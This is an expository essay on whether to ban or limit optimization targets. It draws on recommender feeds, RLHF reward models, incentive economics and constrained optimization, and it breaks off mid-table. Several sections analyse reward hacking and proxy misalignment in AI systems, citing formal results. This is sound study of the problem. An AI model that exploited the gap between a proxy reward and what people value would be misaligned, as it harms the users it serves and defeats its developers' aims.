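# Banning an optimization target outright or limiting how a system pursues it

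## Targets, limits and bans: the background

A short-video app holds far more clips than anyone could watch, so software called a recommender system chooses which one comes next in the viewer's stream of posts, or feed. A simple recommender estimates how many seconds the viewer would spend on each clip and shows the clip with the longest estimate first. Suppose the feed keeps teenagers awake, or fills up with clips about self-harm because people find them hard to stop watching. One remedy is to stop ranking by watch time, which forces the company to find another basis for the order. The other is to keep ranking by watch time but set a limit, for example that at most one in ten thousand clips shown may be harmful.

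A ban on an optimization target changes what a system pursues, while a limit keeps the target but restricts how the system may pursue it. This choice comes up for advertising matched to personal profiles and for AI assistants trained on people's ratings.

A *target* is the quantity that a system's makers build, train or select it to increase. In the feed above, the target is watch time. A *ban* forbids using a quantity as a target, so the system gets no credit for increasing it. A *limit* keeps the target but restricts how hard the system pursues it, by what means, or with what side effects. Technical papers call a limit a constraint.

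Under a limit, unlike a ban, one more unit of the target still improves an option's ranking. If watch time is banned as a target, a clip ranks no higher because it would hold the viewer for another ten seconds. With a cap on harmful clips, those ten seconds still count, and the system goes on favoring whatever produces them among the clips the cap allows. The distinction doesn't depend on how strict the rule is. A complete prohibition of autoplay is a limit because it removes one means of raising watch time but leaves watch time as the target. People can still watch for three hours when watch time is banned as a target.

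Instagram has a limit of this sort. *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023) describes rules that make sensationalist or misleading posts ineligible for recommendation, however much engagement they attract. Engagement is what users do with a service, such as clicks, comments, watch time and return visits. Several of the writers work on Instagram's policies, and they reject the view that its ranking aims to keep people on the app for as long as possible. The rules only decide which posts are eligible for recommendation and don't change how much engagement counts in the ranking.

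### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Watch time is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used as a target in place of what people actually want. Users want entertainment or information, and the company wants revenue over many years. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives the practical reason for using a proxy. A company has no good way to measure how showing one post at one moment affects a user's satisfaction months later, but every post gives immediate feedback on whether the user engaged with it.

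A company's choice of proxy depends a good deal on how it sells advertising. In a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy observe that video services such as YouTube and TikTok typically charge advertisers by the view, which gives them a reason to lengthen sessions. Facebook and X more commonly charge for an action such as a click, so they have more reason to encourage interaction. The three researchers also note that an app could ask users after each post whether they liked it, but they know of no platform that does.

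A proxy that tracks what users value can become less reliable once a system ranks by it. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as a sign that the reader valued the article, according to *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's account of a 2020 workshop of researchers and product managers. Clicks signal interest, but clickbait "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks". YouTube ranked videos by click rate until 2012, then switched to expected watch time. By then, clickbait thumbnails had spread across the site.

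Economists know this pattern as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. A seemingly stable relation between the quantity of money and interest rates had broken down in the early 1970s when officials tried to use it to set policy. The most quoted wording of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audits of British universities.

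A small model shows where the slippage comes from in a feed. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, write the predicted level of a behavior as a sum of four parts:

y = v + b + ξ + e

Here v is what the item is worth to the user on reflection, b is the user's tendency to engage with it for other reasons, ξ is prediction error from limited data, and e is the producer's effort to provoke the behavior. Ranking by y rewards all four, but the user benefits only from v. The proxy can therefore fail even if nobody games it, because the top items will include some with an unusually large b or ξ.

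Gaming does not harm the user in this model. The two competing producers end up putting the same effort into manipulation, so its effects on the ranking cancel out and only the producers are worse off. This looks like a best case, since real producers differ in how far they will go and the model holds the true value of each item fixed.

How far a proxy has drifted from the value it stands for has to be measured on each service. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* describes a study in which researchers asked X users about their values and compared the answers with their feeds. Posts from accounts that users followed reflected those values, but the values in posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify correlated negatively with them. Jonathan Stray, a researcher on recommender systems, argued in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on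 Signals Other Than User Engagement* that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it, and that ranking by engagement makes a better product in many cases. Strathern's sentence is therefore too strong if read literally, because a measure used as a target may get only a little worse, though it sometimes gets ruinously worse.

### How a feed turns predictions into an order

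A recommender learns from a log of what it showed to whom and what each person then did. According to Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Engineers use the log to train a model to predict people's reactions. The training program compares the model's forecast for a past case with the recorded reaction, then adjusts the model's parameters to shrink the error. After a very large number of cases, the model's forecasts in effect reflect how similar users engaged with similar posts. When a user opens the app, a fast first stage cuts the pool of posts to a manageable number, the model forecasts the user's reactions to each, and a formula turns the forecasts into a score that sets the order.

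The formula is usually a weighted sum. A *weight* is the number by which the system multiplies one predicted behavior:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + …

P(like) is the predicted probability that this viewer will like this post, and the sum covers every behavior the company has chosen to count. Leaked TikTok documents, which Milli and colleagues quote, give a sum of this form over likes, comments, plays and expected playing time. X likewise describes its final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

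In August 2026 X published the weights it was using. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the main positive weights, including 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for sharing a post by copying its link. The negative weights are much larger in magnitude. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language account of the code, gives −43.2 for a tap on "not interested" and −234 for a report. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a JOPR blog post on the same code, also reports a weight of 0.004 for each second the viewer is likely to spend on the post.

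The table applies these weights to two imaginary posts, a bicycle repair guide and a taunt aimed at a politician, using invented forecasts for one viewer.

| Predicted behavior | Weight | Guide: forecast | Guide: adds | Taunt: forecast | Taunt: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.005 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 0.010 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
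| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 10 s | 0.040 | 20 s | 0.080 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.02% | −0.009 | 0.1% | −0.043 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| **Score** | | | **0.099** | | **0.165** |

The taunt ranks first, although the viewer is four times as likely to like the guide. A ban on the wrong target can leave a feed much the same. Suppose a rule bans viewing time as a target, and X sets that weight to zero. The guide's score falls to 0.059 and the taunt's to 0.085, so the taunt still ranks first. If the rule instead bans replies as a target but allows viewing time, the guide scores 0.089 and the taunt 0.015, so the guide ranks first.

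A limit, by contrast, could leave the weights unchanged and exclude any post whose predicted chance of a report is above 0.01%. This would exclude the taunt. If its author then softened the wording until the predicted chance was 0.009%, and nothing else changed, the taunt would return with a score of 0.191, higher than before. The limit would have made the post somewhat milder, which may be all that anyone wanted from it, but replies would still add as much to a post's score as they did before.

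Each weight multiplies the chance that a particular viewer will take a certain action. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any effect on the score. Hutchinson's article presents the weights as points per action, and after the release people began to repeat that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note to the code to correct this misreading, as Antipov explains.

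X's formula also has limits. After the sum, the system multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75. It also reduces the scores of further posts by the same author, to 62.5% for the second and eventually to 25%. More recently, Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, reported in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X now labels posts that fish for replies and says it no longer counts predicted replies toward their rank. Mick could not confirm that X had switched on this exclusion. The same thread lists the weight for "not interested" as −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August, so published weights go out of date within months.

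### How developers train a language model on ratings

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are first trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text. To turn a language model into an assistant, developers have people compare answers to the same request and mark the better one. They use these choices to train a second model, called a *reward model*, that gives every answer a score r. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean even odds and a gap of 2 means about 88%. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The target is therefore the score, a proxy for the quality of the answer. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT,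 describes this method with a penalty subtracted from the score when the model drifted too far from its starting behavior. The penalty limits how strongly the model is optimized for the score.

Removing a target from a feed is different from removing one from a language model. In a feed, the model only makes predictions, and the system pursues engagement through a separate formula whose weights an engineer can edit. In a language model, training builds the target into the model's parameters. Dropping a rating from the next round of training does not undo what earlier rounds taught, so the developer may have to train again from an earlier version.

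### The four places where a target can sit

The ranking formula is the most visible home of a target, but there are three others.

| Place | In a video feed | In an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data signal | Recorded seconds of viewing | Recorded thumbs-up clicks and return visits |
| Ranking weight or training reward | The weight on predicted watch time | The reward model's score |
| Launch metric | Average session length in a trial | Share of trial users who come back the next day |
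| Goals for staff | Hours watched per day by the end of the year | Number of weekly users |

The data signal is what the service records and what its models learn to predict. Companies design their products to capture it. TikTok shows one clip at a time and waits for a swipe. According to Edelson, Haugen and McCoy's Knight First Amendment Institute paper, this gives the algorithm a precise reading of how long each user will watch each clip. A model may still predict a signal that has no weight. X's model predicts about sixty things for every post, by JOPR's count, and one of them, whether the viewer will linger on the post at all, has a weight of zero.

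A *launch metric* is the measure a company uses to decide which version of a product to release. Typically the company runs an A/B test, in which it gives one random group of users the current version and another the new one, and compares the results. According to Milli and colleagues, employees usually choose the weights based on A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgment.

The goals that managers set for their staff rank above the tests. John Doerr's 2018 book *Measure What Matters* describes how YouTube's leadership set a goal in 2012 of reaching a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, and how teams across the company worked toward it.

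A rule aimed at one of these places does not cover the other three. If a law forbids any weight on predicted watch time, a company can comply, but its engineers still have to choose the weights for likes, replies and copied links. If they try several combinations and release the one with the longest sessions, they have tuned the formula to watch time even though predicted watch time isn't in it. This can happen without anyone intending to evade the law, because session length is still the launch metric and the team still has an hours goal.

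Rules applied at the other points also have gaps. Removing the goal from the staff's plans doesn't change a formula that is already running. Deleting a data signal works only to the extent that other signals don't carry the same information, and they often do. Some years ago, Black users of Netflix complained that the service seemed to choose film thumbnails by race, and the company replied that it does not ask for race. Narayanan argues in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the two statements are compatible, because a system that personalizes by viewing history can infer something close to race from that history alone.

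The place where a target matters most probably differs from company to company, but the launch metric, which a company uses to decide which versions to release, deserves more attention than it gets. When YouTube moved its ranking to watch time in 2012, total views fell. When Facebook shifted its weights toward interaction in 2018, time on the platform fell. A company that released only versions that raised views would have rejected the YouTube change in testing, and one that released only versions that raised time would have rejected the Facebook change, whatever their engineers thought of the formula. Outsiders can find it hard to learn the formula. Twitter published its ranking code in 2023 without the weights, as Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*. The company adjusted the weights so often that it stored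 them separately, and it had to publish them separately too.

### Other rules that go by the name of a ban

In public debate, "ban" often refers to a ban on something other than a target, such as a product. India banned TikTok in June 2020. This stopped TikTok from pursuing watch time in the country, but it also took away everything people liked about the app and left other companies free to pursue the same target. Instagram introduced its own short-video feed there within two weeks.

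A ban on a type of content, such as the laws against images of child sexual abuse, removes that content no matter how a service ranks the rest. For the ranking system, such a ban is a limit, because it reduces the number of posts the system can choose from but doesn't change what the system optimizes for.

Some rules forbid an input. Legislators who want to restrain feeds have often limited the use of personal data, as in California's SB 976 and one article of the EU's Digital Services Act. A feed without personal data can still rank by average watch time across all users, so such a rule weakens the pursuit of watch time but does not necessarily end it. In 2025, a working group of the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) objected to blanket bans on personalization for a different reason. It called the choice between today's default feeds and non-personalized ones false, because better designs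 for personalized feeds exist.

Finally, a ban on an outcome forbids a result and lets the company choose its method. An example would be a rule that a feed may not shorten teenagers' sleep. This kind of ban is closest to what the public cares about, but it is also the hardest to enforce, because the enforcer has to measure sleep and then show that the feed, and not homework or a rival app, caused the loss. The company may keep watch time as its target in all four places as long as the sleep figures do not fall.

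## Deciding whether a flawed target can be limited or has to go

Whether a limit can control a flawed target depends mostly on what the limit measures. A feed of four posts, with invented numbers, can illustrate this. For each post, the service records how many minutes the average viewer spends on it, how satisfied viewers say they are afterwards on a scale from 0 to 10, and how many viewers in a thousand report it as harmful.

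| Post | Minutes | Satisfaction | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| D | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Post D is a video full of cliffhangers that keeps people up past midnight. Its measured harm is zero because nobody reports a video for costing them sleep.

With minutes as the target, the service shows A. Capping measured harm at 1 excludes A, so the service shows D, which has the most minutes of the remaining posts. A cap of 0 has the same result. Viewers are now less satisfied than with no cap (1 instead of 2) and sleep badly, although measured harm has fallen from 3 to 0.

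A floor on satisfaction works better. If the service may show only posts that score at least 5, B and C qualify, and it shows B. If it ranks by satisfaction instead of minutes, it shows C. The floor helps because it is based on something viewers care about, whereas the cap counts only the harm people report. A stricter cap doesn't fix this, since D passes at any level.

Dropping minutes has a similar weakness, because the service needed satisfaction scores to find C. Without those scores it could not set the floor either, and a ban on minutes might leave it with a random order. The average viewer's satisfaction would then be 4, which is worse than with B or C but better than with A or D. So when nobody can measure what matters, removing the target can still work better than limiting it by the wrong measure. The case for a ban is weaker when the scores are good, because B satisfies viewers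 almost as well as C and keeps them watching twice as long, which matters to a company that sells advertising.

### Why the best reward on a measured task can be zero

Economists have studied the same problem in pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers paid by score to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the tested skills. The paper then shows when a fixed wage is the better choice.

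In their simplest case a homeowner hires a contractor, who divides effort between two tasks. Effort t₁ goes into courtesy, attention to detail and good advice, which nobody can measure. Effort t₂ goes into finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure as x. The contract pays

wage = αx + β

where β is fixed pay and α is the bonus rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom make three assumptions. The contractor's personal cost depends only on total effort, so an hour of care costs as much as an hour of hurry. The job is worthless to the homeowner if t₁ is zero. And the contractor is content to work up to some number of hours without any bonus.

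The best bonus rate is then exactly zero, however well the homeowner can measure timeliness. With any positive bonus, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on care and takes the same effort, so the contractor puts every hour into speed and the job is worthless. With a negative bonus, the contractor neglects timeliness entirely. With no bonus, the contractor doesn't mind how the hours are divided and is willing to follow the homeowner's wishes. A tiny bonus does as much damage as a large one, so in this case limiting α to any value above zero would not help.

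That result depends on the first assumption, that the two tasks compete for the same hours one for one. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. If the homeowner can measure the first task exactly and the other not at all, and the contractor puts some effort into both, the best bonus is

α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is the amount by which work on one task makes further work on the other harder, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as more of it is done. Let B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ all equal 1. If the tasks don't interfere (C₁₂ = 0), the bonus should be 1. If C₁₂ is 0.5, the bonus should be 0.5, and it reaches zero only when C₁₂ reaches 1. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be above 1.

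For a feed, this suggests reducing the weight on minutes in proportion to how much they crowd out what people value. The crowding can be severe, because each place in a feed goes to one post. But it may be slight on a service where people spend the most time watching what they like best, and a ban there would throw away a useful signal. Monitoring can also make it possible to keep a target and limit how it is pursued. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers seldom pay by the piece, and that those who do often inspect quality carefully.

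A serious objection to applying the zero-bonus result to machines is that a contractor without a bonus still does decent work, while a ranking formula with every weight at zero gives every post the same score and so produces no order. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that economists usually assume in single-task models that nobody works without incentive pay. The assumption makes no difference in those models, but it matters a good deal when there are several tasks. The objection is sound for the formula, so anyone who bans a feed's only target has to replace it, even if only with date order.

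It has less force elsewhere. The engineers and managers who run the feed are salaried, so the result applies to them almost unchanged. If their bonuses depend on hours watched, they have a reason to neglect whatever the company doesn't count, and they would keep working without the bonus. A language model is also more like the contractor than the formula. After its initial training on predicting text, it can already write passable answers, so a developer who removes a reward for return visits still has a working model.

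### What happens to the things a target leaves out

The contractor neglects one task during one job. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how far the neglect goes when an optimizer keeps running. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so more of one can mean less of another.

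They first prove that if the machine settles anywhere, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on one the proxy includes, so it would not have settled.

Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality, because well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly.

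Suppose the feed starts with a value of 1 for each attribute in the proxy and 7 for every other attribute, and no attribute can go below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

If the company had stopped a trial midway, it would have seen the proxy and the true total rising together. It would have had good reason to continue, but the true total would have ended lower than it started.

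Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss of utility has no limit. One is that the feasible states above any given level of utility form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, often because of diminishing returns. The other is that at least one attribute the proxy leaves out can fall far enough. The loss follows because, for any chosen level of utility, one of the feasible states at least that good has the highest proxy score. From that state the machine can still gain by sacrificing an omitted attribute, so it eventually exceeds that score, and every feasible state with a higher score is worse than the chosen level.

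Few real feeds fully meet these conditions. Users leave before their well-being falls without limit, and companies change their formulas long before reaching an optimum. The midway trap needs much weaker assumptions and seems to be the more useful warning.

In the same model, a limit is sometimes enough. If the machine has to leave every attribute outside the proxy unchanged, any gain in the proxy is a true gain. Enforcing this is difficult because there are many such attributes and nobody has fully listed them. Another remedy is to revise the proxy regularly so that it always contains the attributes people currently care about most. This works if the machine moves slowly between revisions and doesn't waste resources. If it may waste them, for example by giving up a great deal of diversity for very little revenue, the best protection against the worst case is to switch it off at once. In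 this model, a complete stop is therefore right when nobody can slow the optimizer down or hold it to efficient trades.

### Whether any proxy is safe to maximize

A designer might hope to choose a proxy so well that none of this can happen. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that this hope is nearly always vain. They study policies, meaning rules that fix how a system behaves in each situation, and write J(π) for the average total reward of policy π. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

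J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

so that a move from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Minutes and satisfaction are hackable on the four posts, because A beats B on minutes and loses to it on satisfaction.

A proxy is safe if it gives every policy the same score (a trivial proxy) or ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward (an equivalent proxy). Skalse and colleagues show that no other proxy is safe over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random.

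The argument is easiest to follow for systems that can use a weighted coin toss to choose a policy at the start and then stick with it. Suppose a proxy is unhackable and neither it nor the true reward is trivial. Then some policy is best by both measures and another is worst by both. By mixing these two with different odds, a system can reach every score between the best and worst on either measure. Any third policy therefore ties with some mixture on the proxy and with some mixture on the true reward. If these mixtures were different, a mixture with odds halfway between them would beat the third policy on one measure and lose to it on the other, which would make the proxy hackable. So for every policy, the two mixtures must be the same, which means that the proxy and the true reward rank all policies in the same order.

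If the list of policies is finite, however, every true reward has some safe proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Gradually altering the true reward produces such a proxy at the point where two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. The tie does no harm. Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a robot that cleans three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, but one that rewards only the attic isn't, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

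Banning the target without replacing it corresponds to the trivial proxy. The system earns nothing for more minutes or for anything else, so it has nothing to game but also no guidance. Replacing the banned target with a perfect one corresponds to the equivalent proxy. A limit corresponds to a smaller set of policies, but most limits don't shrink the set enough to avoid the impossibility result. That result still holds for any set that contains a continuous range of policies in every direction, including the set of all policies that score within a small margin of the best on the proxy. A cap on average harm usually leaves such a range, but a short list of approved configurations does not. Some safe proxy exists for such a list, though it may not be the one the company wants to use.

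This kind of safety depends only on how policies are ranked, not on how much anyone loses. Among the four posts, minutes and satisfaction agree on only one pair, A and D, the two that viewers like least. They disagree on B and C, yet a service that shows only B and C treats its viewers well, because the wrong choice lowers their satisfaction by only one point. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict".

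*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that fits practical decisions better. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving for an automated car. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. If the base policy for the four posts is random order, average satisfaction is 4. The satisfaction floor raises it to 6, and the harm cap lowers it to 1. Minutes don't meet the correlation requirement, because they correlate negatively with satisfaction across the four posts. A company can check that correlation in its own data before debating how to design a limit.

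### When longer sessions leave people worse off

Most services can't check this for most posts, because they see what people do but rarely ask how they feel about it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, examines what goes wrong even when a platform aims only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

Each user in their model has an impulsive side, which moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a reflective side, whose judgment counts as the user's real interest. Let v be the average value of an item to the reflective side and W the value of the same time spent elsewhere. After each item the reflective side still wants more with probability q. Each item hooks the impulsive side with probability p. A session then has a part that the user wants, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, followed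 by p/(1 − p) items that the user watches only because it is hard to stop. This gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0, the average session lasts five items and the benefit is 5. Suppose the platform changes its content and the average session doubles to ten items. If the change raised q to 0.9, the benefit doubles to 10. If it raised p to 5/6 instead, the benefit falls to zero, and with any higher p the user would do better to delete the app. The session data are the same in both cases until the user quits.

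Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content with the longest sessions isn't the content with the greatest benefit, it either hooks people more (higher p) or holds their interest longer while giving them less per item (higher q, lower v). This is because if p is no higher, the longer session must come from a higher q. If v were also no lower, the benefit would be at least as great, and there would be no conflict. An example of the second case is a series of poor tutorials that takes half an hour to answer a question that one good video answers in two minutes.

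They also show that engagement is a good target when no item hooks people much and all items have similar value. Content that maximizes session length then gives nearly the greatest possible benefit. With hook probabilities of at most 5%, item values within 0.1 of 2, and an ideal session of five items, the loss is at most about 1.1 out of a benefit of about 5.

They compare the platform to a party host who refills whichever bowl empties fastest, which works for salad but not for potato chips. They don't conclude that the host should stop serving chips, though they say a ban could be best for cigarettes. If the content that hooks people is also somewhat more enjoyable, the best feed in their model contains some of it. This favors keeping the target and limiting that content, provided someone can identify it, which can't be done from session length alone. None of this depends on the company's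 motives, so changing how it earns money would not solve the problem by itself.

### A charge, a cap or a zero

If the target stays, a regulator can restrain its pursuit either by charging for harm or by capping it. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, compared these two instruments for goods such as clean air. With full information they do equally well, because for every price there is a quantity that leads to the same result. The difference comes from what the regulator doesn't know about costs. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is

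Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, C″ (positive) is how sharply the cost curve bends, and B″ (negative) is how sharply the benefit curve bends. A price lets a firm clean up more when that proves cheap and less when it proves expensive, which saves money. It also makes the amount of clean air uncertain, which is dangerous where a small miss matters a lot. With σ² and C″ at 1, a gently bending benefit curve (B″ = −0.5) gives the price an advantage of 0.25. A sharply bending one (B″ = −3) gives the quantity an advantage of 1. Weitzman's example of a sharp bend is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming.

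He also thought that prices go disastrously wrong more often than quantities do, particularly where marginal costs are nearly flat, so that a small error in the price produces a large change in behavior. The four posts show the same sensitivity. If the service is charged 0.3 minutes for each unit of measured harm, A still leads D by 9.1 to 9. At 0.4 minutes, D leads by 9 to 8.8, and measured harm drops from 3 to 0. A cap at least makes the harm figure predictable, but the charge and the cap rely on the same incomplete measure, and either can lead the service to show D.

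If the quantity is the weight that a company may give to minutes, a ban sets it to zero. Zero is best only if even the first small amount of weight does at least as much harm as good, or in symbols B′(0) ≤ C′(0). Weitzman assumes the opposite, so his formula compares only moderate settings and can never show that a ban is best. *The Weitzman price corner* (Goodkind and Coggins, 2015) extends the comparison to industries that respond to a tax by cleaning up completely or not at all. When costs are very uncertain, such outcomes give the tax an extra advantage, which can make it the better choice even where the standard advice favors a quantity limit.

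Showing that a target does harm at its present strength is therefore not enough to justify a ban. Suppose the service ranks the four posts by satisfaction plus w times minutes. C leads as long as w is below 1/3, so a small weight on minutes does no damage here. B leads from 1/3 to 1, and A leads above 1. Requiring a weight of zero would need a reason from outside the ranking, such as an inspector who can tell whether a weight is zero but can't tell 0.3 from 1.3.

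*Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang, 2026), which borrows Weitzman's title, reaches a firmer conclusion from less information. The regulator knows the average harm per unit of consumption but not which people cause it, and can use any schedule of charges. It prepares for the worst case, in which the heaviest users cause all the harm. The best policy is then a ceiling on consumption that leaves everyone below it alone. If consumption is all or nothing, the best policy is either a ban or no rule. If the regulator knows that heavier users do less harm per unit, a uniform charge equal to the average harm is better.

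For feeds, Kang's model supports limiting the heaviest users' hours more than banning watch time as a target. But the model concerns harm to other people, and much of the harm from a feed falls on the viewer. Also, a regulator with good data on heavy users would do better to use that data than to plan for the worst case.

### Six questions to ask about a target

The first two questions below matter most. If the target itself is harmful, restricting how a system pursues it won't help much, and if nobody can measure the harm, nobody can write a limit that controls it.

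1. Does harm rise with the target itself? A company can give up autoplay or posts about self-harm and keep minutes as its target. A teenager's extra hour at one in the morning is different, because the hour is the harm. Old A/B tests can help to separate the two. If releases that raised minutes by harmless means, such as faster loading, also made people sleep less, the problem lies in the target.

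2. Can anyone measure the harm? A limit on single posts needs a number for each post, soon enough to affect the ranking. A quarterly survey of sleep is too slow for that, though it can still show whether the whole feed is getting worse. It is also worth watching the posts that rise once a limit takes effect. One employee who sat through D would have noticed what the reports missed.

3. How strong is the optimizer? A person who picks posts by hand with minutes in mind will miss most of the worst ones, and a system that searches millions of posts will find them. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and others, who optimized hand-made proxies in nine settings and got reward hacking in five. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider the extreme case of a highly capable AI with a fixed target that depends only on outcomes. Under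 their conditions random or simple behavior is safe, competence causes the disaster, and the right restriction on capability yields good results as well as safety. A feed is far from that extreme. Still, a limit that held last year needs a new test whenever the model behind the ranking improves.

4. Does the operator profit from pressing against the limit? Under the satisfaction floor of 5, the service gains four minutes per viewer if A's score creeps up from 2 to 5, perhaps because someone moved the survey to a more cheerful moment. A ban doesn't remove this temptation. A service that ranks by satisfaction shows C, and would gain seven minutes by slipping back to A. A ban may be easier to police, though, since Weitzman notes that a pass-or-fail check can cost much less than measurement on a scale. A subscription business that earns the same from light and heavy users has less reason to press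 in the first place.

5. Is there a better target? Every realistic replacement is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, so that alone can't disqualify it. The useful comparison is between the old target and the new one after each has been under pressure for a while, with date order or some other simple rule as the base.

6. What is lost without this target? Every viewer leaves a record of minutes, but only some answer surveys, so a small service that gives up minutes may have little else to personalize with. If its content is mostly salad, its users would lose something they valued. A company can estimate the loss with an A/B test of the feed without the target. The test should last for months, because the zero-to-ten scores of the first week won't show who eventually leaves.

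## Setting limits on how a target is pursued

Once a company has decided to keep a target, someone has to write the limit in a form that a computer can apply. The most direct form is a budget for harm. Let J_R(π) be the average reward under a policy π, for example minutes watched per session, and J_C(π) the average cost, for example harmful posts per thousand shown. The company picks a cap d and solves

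maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Most training programs can only improve a single number, so engineers fold the condition into the score as a penalty:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Mathematicians call λ a Lagrange multiplier. We can see why this gives the same answer by imagining an opponent who chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the cap, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If the policy stays within the cap, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the reward. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that stay within the cap.

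In practice a simple update takes the opponent's place. Each unit added to λ lowers L by J_C − d, so the program raises λ when the cost is above the cap and reduces it when the cost is below:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is the step size. With d = 2, η = 0.1 and λ starting at zero, a run might look like this:

| Round | Observed cost | Excess over the cap | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.3 |
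| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |

### A cap works like a price

After the fourth round, each unit of cost takes 0.6 off the score, just as if a regulator charged the company 0.6 minutes for it. The regulator in Weitzman's comparison had to guess the right charge, but here the program calculates it from the cap. If a new kind of post makes harm more profitable, λ rises until the cost is back at 2. If λ settles at zero, the cap isn't restricting anything.

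Finding λ this way requires exceeding the cap first. In the run above, the final λ is the step size times the total excess (0.1 × 6), and the cost was over the cap in three of the four rounds. A larger step size shortens this phase but can make λ overshoot. Starting from the previous run's λ is usually better.

The cap also holds only on average. Suppose a service can show one of three feeds:

| Feed | Minutes | Cost |
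|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 5 |
| Y | 4 | 0 |
| Z | 6 | 2 |

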